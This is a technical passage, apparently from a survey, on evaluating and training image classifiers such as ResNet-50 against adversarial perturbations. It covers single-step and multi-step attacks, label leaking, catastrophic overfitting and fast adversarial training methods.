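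The three attacks are easiest to compare when the researcher runs them on the same pictures at every ε. The researcher should also plot a curve that counts a picture as correct only if ResNet-50 classifies it correctly under all three attacks. If the model misclassifies 60 pictures out of 100 under PGD and 50 under Square Attack, the number it misclassifies under at least one of the two could be anywhere from 60 to 100, and the researcher cannot work it out from the separate accuracy figures.

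*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* tests AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, while many papers report only 8/255. Ordinarily trained networks must be tested at even smaller sizes. Tang and colleagues combined nine attacks, some with ℓ1 or ℓ2 limits, against an ordinary Vision Transformer. Of the pictures it initially classified correctly, the network still got 22.3% right at the smallest sizes, which include 0.5/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks, and 0.06% at the middle sizes, which include 2/255. Under attacks this strong, nearly all the differences between ordinary networks appear below 2/255, while a single-step curve can still show large differences at 16/255.

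## Ordinary training choices that move the curve

Training a ResNet-50 without adversarial pictures still involves choices about data augmentation, label smoothing, training length and pretraining data. These choices can greatly change accuracy under FGSM. When they raise it, the network is often no harder to fool, and the attack's single step just moves the picture in a less effective direction.

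### The main comparison

Tang and colleagues studied eleven training techniques by training networks with and without each one, keeping all other settings the same. They tried eight on ResNet-50, and the table shows all of these but adversarial training. Each effect in the table summarises all the architectures on which they tried that technique, except in the last row.

| Technique | Setting | Effect on adversarial robustness |
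|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | Higher against almost all attacks |
| Mixup | α = 0.2 | Lower worst-case score |
| AugMix | Its original settings | Lower worst-case score |
| Weight averaging | Decay of 0.9999 | Slightly lower for most architectures |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 100 passes, then 30 on the usual 1,000 categories | Lower worst-case score |
| Self-supervised pre-training (MoCo v2) | 200 passes, then 100 with labels | No evident effect |
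| AdamW, an alternative optimiser | Small learning rate | Lower for ResNets |

The worst-case score is the share of initially correct pictures that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in the set, which includes FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at 0.5, 2 or 8/255. A picture misclassified under PGD counts as a failure even if the model classifies it correctly under FGSM, so a technique can raise the single-step curve while lowering the worst-case score. The researchers reported ResNet-50's separate FGSM results as graphs, so the table gives only the direction of each change.

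The earlier curves from Tang and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues already include the effect of label smoothing, because both groups normally used it.

### Confidence and the direction of the step

The softmax function turns the network's scores z into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Substituting this into the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, gives the input gradient:

∇L = Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong categories k

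Each wrong category contributes to the gradient a direction that would raise its score relative to the correct category's, weighted by its probability. When the network is very confident in the correct category, these weights are tiny, so the gradient is too. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient doesn't by itself weaken the attack unless it rounds to zero.

Confidence also changes the relative sizes of the weights, which can change the signs. The table shows how the gradient changes when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. It uses the earlier example of a network that gives the correct category a score of 10 and its nearest rival 6, and assumes that the other 998 categories score 0.

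| Scores multiplied by | Probability of the correct category | Nearest rival's share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rounds to 100% | None, because the gradient rounds to zero |
| 2 | 99.97% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 2.0% |

At a factor of 2, the step is directed almost entirely toward the nearest rival category, which is usually the easiest to reach. At 0.5, the 998 distant categories have 98% of the weight, and much of the step may be wasted on them. All four networks have the same decision boundaries, and so the same true robust accuracy, but their single-step curves could differ widely.

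A researcher can check whether the scale of the model's scores raised the accuracy curve by repeating FGSM with a different loss, the score of the highest-scoring incorrect category minus the correct category's score. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change the signs of this loss's gradient. If accuracy is much lower with the new loss, the original curve was high partly because of the scale of the scores.

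### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the usual target, 100% for the correct category, with a slightly less certain one. With a strength of s and K categories, the standard version gives the correct category 1 − s + s/K and every other category s/K. At s = 0.1 on ImageNet, those targets are 90.01% and 0.01%. A network matches them, and so minimizes the loss, when the correct category's score is ln(0.9001/0.0001) ≈ 9.1 above every other score. Without smoothing, a wider gap always lowers the loss.

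*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing protects a network by reducing the difference between the input gradients of its scores. A linear model in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) helps to show when this would work. If the scores changed in straight lines, the smallest ℓ∞ change that lets category k overtake the correct category y would be

ε = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

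The attack size needed is the gap between the two scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the difference between their gradients. If the gap is 4 and an attack can close it by 8 per level, the attacker needs half a level. That doesn't change if label smoothing halves both numbers. The network becomes more robust only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the gap does, which *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* found in adversarially trained networks.

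*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks only on unaltered pictures and found that smoothing of just 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as the smoothing increased, which suggests that the decision boundaries did not move far enough to explain the 32-point gain under FGSM.

The same paper found that heavy smoothing separated the scores into two more distinct groups, which suggests an explanation beyond the scale of the scores. If a network has learned to keep the correct score a fixed distance above the rest, that gap may stay constant over much of the area around a picture, then shrink steeply near the boundary. The gradient in the flat region is a poor guide to where the drop begins, so an attack that moves further or starts elsewhere has a better chance of finding it.

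*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) supports this reading. It found that larger steps, restarts and different starting points were the key to breaking smoothed networks, and concluded that smoothing gives no real or stable robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that even PGD greatly overstated the robustness of networks trained with both smoothing and noisy single-step adversarial training, a case of gradient masking.

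The evidence from ImageNet is less consistent. Tang and colleagues found improvements against almost all of their attacks, so some of the gain may be real. But their PGD attack took small steps that could not cross the whole permitted range, which makes it especially weak against smoothed networks. Kurakin and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction, with accuracy on adversarial pictures rising by 1 to 1.5 points when they turned off label smoothing, dropout or both. However, they were using adversarial training, and the figure doesn't separate the effects of the two techniques.

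### Mixed and distorted pictures

Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1, multiplies one picture by λ and the other by 1 − λ, adds them, and blends the labels in the same proportions. With the setting α = 0.2 that Tang and colleagues used, about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one picture. Blended labels discourage extreme confidence, much as label smoothing does, so Mixup could raise single-step accuracy in the same way.

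Other methods distort the picture and leave its label alone:

- AutoAugment applies combinations of distortions, such as rotations and colour changes, that an automated search found useful.
- RandAugment skips the search. It picks a few distortions at random from a fixed list and applies them all at one chosen strength.
- AugMix distorts a picture in several ways, blends the results with the original, and usually adds a penalty when the network's predictions for different versions disagree.

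These distortions are much larger than an adversarial change and don't depend on the network's gradients. They may make the network rely on different features, but there is no obvious reason they would move its decision boundaries away from the photographs in the directions an attacker would choose.

*Improving Model Generalization by Agreement of Learned Representations from Data Augmentation* (2021) used FGSM at three increasing sizes to attack ResNet-50s trained for 270 epochs.

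| Training | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 31.8% | 21.0% | 15.1% |
| Mixup and AutoAugment | 35.0% | 26.4% | 20.7% |

Adding AutoAugment raised accuracy by 3.2 points at the smallest attack size and 5.6 at the largest, making the curve higher and flatter. The paper's own method, which trains the network to give similar predictions for two altered versions of a picture, did best on average when combined with AutoAugment and Mixup. All the configurations that performed well included Mixup.

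The gain probably doesn't carry over to stronger attacks. Tang and colleagues found that data augmentation, tested with Mixup and AugMix, reduced the worst-case score. They didn't test AutoAugment or RandAugment, and the two studies trained different networks, so this isn't a direct test of the ResNet-50s in the table. Still, if augmentation mainly made the single step less effective, one would expect a flatter single-step curve and a lower worst-case score.

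Papers on augmentation often test adversarial robustness only with a single-step attack. *DiffuseMix* (2024), which uses an image generator to alter training pictures, follows a series of earlier papers in measuring robustness by error under FGSM. It tests a small residual network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two sets of small pictures. A lower error under FGSM could mean that the network is more robust or only that its gradients are less useful to the attack.

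The same problem affects comparisons between architectures. Tang and colleagues point out that many studies trained Transformers with heavy augmentation and convolutional networks without it, so a difference between their curves could come from the training recipe rather than the architecture.

### Random noise

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tried training Inception v3 on small random changes, which take less computation to produce than adversarial ones. They kept their adversarial training procedure but replaced the adversarial pictures with noisy ones. One kind of noise moved every colour value up or down by ε, as FGSM does, but chose the direction at random instead of following the gradient. The other drew each change from a bell curve with a standard deviation of half of ε and cut it off at ε. They then tested the networks with FGSM.

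| Training | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Bell-curve noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 31.8% |

Random-sign noise lowered accuracy by 1.9 points at 2/255 and by 4.0 points at 16/255, and Gaussian noise lowered it slightly more. These differences are too large to be sampling error, but variation between training runs might account for some of them.

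The effects of random changes to an image mostly cancel out, so a network can learn to tolerate them without becoming any more robust to changes in the one direction FGSM uses.

The effect of noise on curvature may explain why accuracy fell. For small noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each colour value, the average training loss is roughly

L(x) + (σ²/2) Σ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

The first-order terms cancel, and the remaining sum measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the picture. Training on noise penalises that curvature, which makes the single step more effective. The losses in the table grow with ε, as this explanation predicts. But the comparison used only FGSM, so the networks trained on noise could be equally or even slightly more robust under a multi-step attack.

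### Weight averaging and pre-training

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose parameters are a running average of those that training produces:

average ← 0.9999 × average + 0.0001 × current

With this decay, the average reaches back about 10,000 training steps, or four passes through ImageNet in batches of 512. It smooths out random variation between steps and often raises clean accuracy a little. Researchers often describe averaged weights as lying in a flatter part of the training loss, meaning that the loss changes little when the parameters change. The single-step curve depends instead on how the network responds to changes in the picture. Tang and colleagues found a slight loss of adversarial robustness with averaging for most architectures.

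Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the organisers drew the competition set, gives the network useful features before it learns the 1,000 competition categories. Learning to separate about 21,000 categories could change how confident the network is and which features it uses. In the tests on ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, this pre-training reduced the worst-case score but improved robustness to natural changes in the pictures.

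Tang and colleagues tested MoCo v2, which pre-trains without labels, only on ResNet-50 and reported no evident effect on robustness. The network learns to recognise that two altered versions came from the same photograph, which might be expected to make it less sensitive to small changes. However, the alterations are random cropping and recolouring, which, like ordinary augmentation, do not train the network against changes that follow its own gradient.

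### Newer recipes

PyTorch trained its second set of ResNet-50 weights with many of these techniques combined. The training uses label smoothing, Mixup, weight averaging and a simpler relative of RandAugment, and it runs for 600 passes through the data instead of 90. It also erases random patches of pictures and pastes parts of one photograph into another. A single-step curve for these weights therefore can't show which of these changes moved it.

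If Räber and colleagues attacked these weights, label smoothing could help explain why their ResNet-50 was so much more accurate under FGSM than under a ten-step attack.

Maho and colleagues' multi-step ℓ2 test gives a better idea of how much a newer recipe can gain. To halve the accuracy of the weights from timm, whose recipes often include RandAugment, the attacker needed a change 1.5 times as large as for PyTorch's weights. The adversarially trained weights required a change about 26 times as large.

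## Training on single-step attacks

Adversarial training can raise accuracy under single-step attacks much more than any ordinary training recipe. The form that takes the least compute makes its training pictures with FGSM or another one-step attack, which adds only one gradient computation per batch. But a network can score well on such pictures without becoming harder to fool, if its loss surface becomes curved in a way that stops a single gradient step from finding the harmful changes. Single-step accuracy rises whether or not the network has become harder to fool, so checking this reliably requires testing it with a stronger attack.

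### The first ImageNet experiment

Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small pictures such as handwritten digits. Kurakin and colleagues then applied it to Inception v3 on ImageNet. For each batch of 32 pictures, their program did the following:

1. It replaced 16 pictures with attacked versions, computed on the network as it stood at that moment, and left the other 16 unaltered.
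2. It drew a separate ε for each attacked picture.
3. It computed a weighted loss over all 32 pictures and updated the parameters.

They found it important to mix both kinds of picture in one batch, because batch normalisation uses averages over the batch. With m pictures in the batch, k of them attacked, the loss was

Loss = (Σ L(unaltered) + λ Σ L(attacked)) / ((m − k) + λk)

With λ = 0.3, the 16 attacked pictures had a combined weight of 4.8 out of 20.8, or 23%. This low weight helped protect clean accuracy.

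When the researchers trained with one fixed ε, the network became robust only to attacks of that size. They therefore drew each ε at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8 levels, ignored the sign and cut the values off at 16. About half of the attacks were smaller than 5 levels.

The main experiment used the one-step attack towards the least likely category, which had worked better for training than FGSM. All the attacks in this table also target that category.

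| ε | Ordinary training, one step | Adversarial training, one step | Adversarial training, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.1% |
| 4/255 | 27.2% | 74.0% | 7.5% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

At an attack size of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.8 points. Under the iterative attack, the adversarially trained network was 1.5% accurate, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. When the iterative attack moved away from the true label instead, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%.

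Adding two blocks of layers reduced the loss of clean accuracy to 0.6 points, and doubling the network's width brought accuracy under single-step attacks close to clean accuracy. Larger networks also tended to do better under iterative attacks, but none came near its clean accuracy.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM itself, the network classified attacked pictures better than unaltered ones.

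| Attack used for training and testing | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely category | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The attack raised accuracy from 76.6% to 88.7%, so the network classified at least 6,050 of the 50,000 validation pictures correctly only after they were attacked. That is more than half of the pictures it had misclassified.

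FGSM needs the true label to compute the loss, so its pattern of raised and lowered colour values depends on that label. The researchers believe this pattern is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn. The perturbation added to a picture of a suspension bridge then effectively marks it as a suspension bridge, and the network can lower its training loss just as well by recognising the perturbation as by recognising the bridge.

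The effect disappeared when they used attacks that do not need the true label, as the second row of the table shows. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more. They recommend computing test attacks from the network's own prediction instead of the true label. If the network misclassifies a picture, the perturbation is based on the wrong label and cannot reveal the right one.

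Changing the label only in the test, however, makes no difference to pictures that the network already classifies correctly. It therefore stops accuracy from exceeding clean accuracy, except through a few accidental corrections, but a different attack is needed to show whether the network recognises the remaining pictures or gets their labels from the perturbation.

A shorter comparison of training attacks suggests that the label used to compute the attack matters a great deal. Under FGSM at 16/255, a network trained on FGSM was 83.2% accurate. A network trained on the predicted-label version was 40.0% accurate, hardly better than an ordinary network at 36.7%.

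Earlier researchers had not noticed label leaking because the effect was small in their experiments. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier from the paper that introduced FGSM and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test pictures, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

### The degenerate minimum

The network trained on least-likely-class pictures failed under iterative attacks. Label leaking cannot explain this, because the least-likely-class attack does not use the true label. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the quantity that single-step training minimises.

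Ideally, training would lower the highest loss anywhere within ε of each picture. Single-step training lowers the loss at one point, x_adv, and the network's own gradient determines where that point is. A sufficiently flexible network can make this loss small in two ways:

- L(x_adv) ≈ max L ≈ 0. No change within the limit does much harm, so the network is robust.
- L(x_adv) ≪ max L. Harmful changes exist, but the gradient at the original picture does not lead to them.

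Tramèr and colleagues call the non-robust solution a degenerate minimum. The training loss at x_adv can be equally low for the robust and non-robust solutions, so minimizing it does not favor the robust one.

They found strong evidence of a degenerate minimum in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. A single-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network but 7% on the adversarially trained one, and the average cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradient had not vanished and was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in a less useful direction.

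The next table gives error rates rather than accuracies, for attacks of size 16/256 towards the least likely category. "Inception v4" is a separate, ordinarily trained network.

| Attack | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error of adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
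| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

As expected, the ordinary network made far fewer errors when the attack used Inception v4's gradient than when it used the network's own. The adversarially trained network made more errors under the Inception v4 attack, so another network's gradient revealed its weaknesses better than its own did. Even a random first step caused more errors than a first step along the gradient.

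Adversarial training weakened the attack itself, so attacks computed on the trained network fooled other networks less often. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the pictures made with the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made with the adversarially trained one. If the network had simply become used to the pictures it saw in training, attacks computed on it should have fooled other networks as often as before.

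Tramèr and colleagues addressed this with ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the attacks on training pictures from the gradients of other, fixed networks, including a ResNet-v2-50. The network being trained cannot alter those gradients. Inception v3's highest error under a range of transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but its error under the white-box single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. White-box iterative attacks still succeeded about as often as before. The method therefore protects mainly against attackers who cannot compute the network's gradients.

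### Random starts

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, showed that single-step training can produce networks that withstand PGD. They used the uniform random start described earlier: noise η of up to ε, a gradient step of 1.25ε and a cut back to the limit. The change to each training picture is

δ = clip(η + 1.25ε · sign(∇L(x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

About 62% of the colour values end up exactly ε away from the original, and the rest are spread between 0.25ε and ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The random start that Tramèr and colleagues had used leaves every value either unchanged or exactly ε away.

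The choice of random start strongly affected robust accuracy on handwritten digits. Over ten training runs, the older random start averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed completely. The new one averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

### ResNet-50 and "free" training

Wong and colleagues compared their method with an earlier shortcut called "free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the picture. The program trains on each batch m times in a row, updating the network and the perturbation together each time. The next batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. To keep the total computation close to that of ordinary training, the program makes only 1/m as many passes through the data.

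Random-start training needs two backward passes per batch, one for the perturbation and one for the parameters, so each epoch takes twice as much computation as in ordinary training. It offsets this by needing fewer epochs.

Both methods produced a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet task. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten random restarts, at the same ε as in training.

| Training method | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
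|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% |
| Random start | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% |

Random-start training and free training have nearly the same accuracy under PGD at 2/255, and free training is about a point more accurate at 4/255. Its clean accuracy is also 3.5 to 5 points higher. PyTorch's original ResNet-50 weights reach roughly 76% clean accuracy, and random-start training falls about 15 points below that at 2/255 and 21 points below it at 4/255.

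The advantage of random starts is speed. Training took 12.14 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, compared with 52.20 hours for free training. Part of this gap came from mixed precision, which stores some numbers in a shorter format and which only the random-start run used. With mixed precision, free training took 38.76 hours, about three times as long as random-start training.

Much of the gain came from the training schedule. Wong and colleagues made only 15 passes through the data, began with small pictures, and raised and lowered the learning rate in a cycle. When they gave free training the same schedule and amount of computation, it reached at most 27.81% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, with 50.48% clean accuracy. They had not tuned the schedule for free training, and they warn against concluding that free training doesn't work with it.

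These results are the best evidence that single-step training can make a ResNet-50 more robust on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses nearly all its accuracy to a multi-step attack of 4/255. But the test used only PGD, and accuracy would probably be lower under AutoAttack, as it was for Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks can fail completely after a small change in settings. Wong and colleagues trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with PGD.

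| Starting point and step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture, 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy does not show which networks have failed. Those networks had usually been robust earlier in training, then suddenly lost their robustness. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting.

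Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such collapse, also on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one. Training had therefore been making the network more robust before it moved to a degenerate solution.

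In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the collapse in much finer detail by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saving the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of a pass through the data.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
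| Cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy probably rose because the attack had become almost harmless. The network was then effectively training on ordinary pictures, which gives higher clean accuracy than training on attacked ones.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and examined networks with weights between the averaged and collapsed ones. Across these networks, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by roughly 70% to 77% of its starting value. This direct measurement supports Tramèr and colleagues' argument, because a robust and a non-robust network had almost the same single-step training loss. Minimizing that loss therefore does not push a collapsed network back toward robustness.

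Pictures that the network had classified correctly by a small margin before its PGD accuracy fell tended to fail first, and 16% of the initially robust pictures failed at least 100 batches before the median one. The similarity between the training attack and PGD started to fall 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy did, but a researcher who checks only once per pass through the data would miss this earlier drop.

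### Keeping the loss close to linear

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly drops. Wong and colleagues checked for this after each pass by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training pictures. Stopping early prevented the network trained without a random start from losing its robustness. It reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

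Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives the network more varied perturbations, including sizes between zero and ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing multi-step training so that every colour value moved by exactly ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the usual version, so varied sizes were not necessary. They attributed the benefit to shorter steps, for which the linear approximation is more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest usable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was again 0% at 10/255.

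Their own remedy, GradAlign, acts on the linearity of the loss directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

Here η is a random change within the limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradient is the same everywhere within ε of the picture, the cosine is 1, the penalty is zero, and FGSM finds the worst change exactly. The penalty discourages the sharp changes in gradient that make a single step fail. Computing it requires differentiating a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

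de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed a cheaper method called N-FGSM. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to each colour value, takes a full FGSM step of ε from there, and does not cut the result back to the limit:

x_train = x + η + ε · sign(∇L(x + η, y)), with η between −2ε and +2ε

One way to train on single-step attacks is to add random noise to each picture before the gradient step, and to treat the noise as a way of varying the training pictures rather than as part of the attack. If the noise moves the starting point far from the original picture, cutting the total change back to ε can undo much of the gradient step and leave mostly noise. Without the cut, every picture gets the full step.

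N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter changes prevent collapse. At ε = 8/255, it typically changes a colour value by about 12/255 and at most by 24/255, yet the networks did not collapse in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. De Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise left the loss about as smooth as GradAlign did. A loss that stays close to linear therefore explains both results better than shorter changes do.

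### Adjusting the step and the weights

*SORA* (2026) traces the collapse to training with one large, fixed step size. The network can learn to lower its loss just where that step lands and leave it high elsewhere within the limit. The paper's method instead adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. It compares g, the gradient at the randomly shifted picture, with g′, the gradient at the attacked picture:

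v = Σ sign(gᵢ) g′ᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and v is 1. The largest step for the next batch is 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε, where v is averaged over recent batches. For ε = 8/255, a v of 0.5 gives a largest step of about 10 levels, and a v of zero gives about 5. Each colour value gets a random step between zero and that size. Training already computes both gradients, so the method adds almost no computation.

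Pan changes the network's weights instead of the attack. When accuracy under PGD on a set of held-out pictures falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program resets the weights to their running average. On CIFAR-10, none of the four runs with this rule collapsed, while the same training method without it collapsed in about half of its runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% across the four runs. Three of them never needed a reset, so the evidence for the reset itself is weak. The rule also did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

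*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* replaces the loss on the attacked picture with an upper bound that also grows with how much the attack changes the network's scores. The bound can therefore stay high even when the loss on an attacked picture is low, if the scores still change a lot.

### Comparing the remedies

For a long time, these methods were hard to compare because each paper used its own network and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than 20 of them three times each under common settings. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for some of them. LIET is a single-step method that removes label information during training.

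| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |
| Random start | 43.1% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| Free | 44.3% | 13.5% | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 18.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 17.9% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| Multi-step, with weight averaging | 50.5% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |

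N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign and takes a third of the time, which agrees with the original comparison. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than multi-step training, so it lost the main advantage of a single-step method. LIET nearly matched multi-step training on both datasets in less than half the time.

Plain FGSM looks better in this table than it would in normal use. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD during training, so a later collapse did not lower a run's score. This selection still missed some failures. One method, ELLE, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Those AutoAttack figures would be consistent with two runs near 47% and a collapsed one near 3%.

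### Evidence from ImageNet and from small pictures

Most of the evidence on catastrophic overfitting and its remedies comes from small pictures and smaller residual networks than ResNet-50.

| Result | Network | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Label leaking and the degenerate minimum | Mainly Inception v3 | Full ImageNet |
| Random-start and free training at 2/255 and 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Full ImageNet |
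| Adaptive step size at 8/255 | A version of ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100, with 100 of the 1,000 categories |
| Collapse from 40.1% to 0.0%, and the limit of random starts | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 |
| N-FGSM's original comparison | Small residual networks | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN |
| Benchmark of more than 20 methods | ResNet-18 and a close relative | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet |
| Collapse within 100 batches | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 |

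The ImageNet-100 test in *SORA* shows that the problem also occurs on larger pictures. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 left 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 18.56% for the adaptive method. Clean accuracy was 15.98% with plain FGSM and 57.26% with the adaptive method, so a failed network can lose clean accuracy too, although it kept it on CIFAR-10.

The ResNet-50 results do not show that a random start is safe at larger sizes, because Wong and colleagues used an ε of at most 4/255 on ImageNet, while the failures on CIFAR-10 began at 10/255. A limit found on CIFAR-10 may not apply to ImageNet. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values, so a step with the same ε is seven times as long in the ℓ2 norm, and the linear approximation could fail at a smaller ε.

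### Recognising such a network from its curve

The clearest sign that training on single-step attacks has distorted the results is a curve that rises above clean accuracy, because an attack that raises the loss should not make a network more accurate than it is on unaltered pictures. This can come from label leaking, as with the 88.7% accuracy on ImageNet, or from catastrophic overfitting. An increase of a few points between two attack sizes means little, since ordinary networks show that too.

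Another sign of collapse is that accuracy dips at small attack sizes, then peaks near the ε used in training. *SORA* plots this for a collapsed network trained at 8/255, whose accuracy under FGSM drops sharply at 2/255 and is high again at 6/255. A test at 8/255 alone would miss the dip, and so would a curve that starts at 4/255. A smallest-change curve shows the failure more plainly, because pictures misclassified at 2/255 still count as misclassified at 8/255.

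The same plot includes steps in the opposite direction, which should lower the loss and make the pictures easier to classify. The collapsed network's accuracy still drops sharply at 6/255 in that direction. This check needs no new gradient because the program just subtracts the gradient's signs instead of adding them.

A network can have a smooth accuracy curve under single-step attacks and still be vulnerable to iterative ones. The Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained with a random ε had no dip in its curve and never exceeded its clean accuracy, but its accuracy was only 1.5% under an iterative attack. Its single-step curve was suspiciously flat, with 77.6% on unaltered pictures and 73.9% at 16/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues, which withstands PGD fairly well, falls from 67.0% to 44.5% under FGSM at only 4/255.

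A weak follow-up attack can miss a network's vulnerability. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the network was failing under ten-step PGD. If a researcher can compute only one gradient per picture, taking a random step before the gradient step is a useful check. Adding the random step raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%.

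## Training on multi-step attacks

Single-step training fails when the gradient at the original picture no longer leads to the changes that cause misclassification. Multi-step training recomputes the gradient several times, so it usually finds those changes and trains the network on them. ResNet-50s trained this way classify about a third of pictures correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, while an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies none correctly. They also misclassify roughly one more unaltered picture in ten than an ordinary ResNet-50 does.

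### One training step

Training looks for the parameters w that solve

min over w of the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; w) ], with every δᵢ between −ε and ε

The average is over the training pictures x and their labels y, and a short PGD attack approximates the inner maximum. To train a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, Liu and colleagues used three attack steps, each of size 2ε/3, or about 2.67 levels. For each batch of 512 pictures, the program applies the usual augmentation, runs this attack, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, treating δ as fixed.

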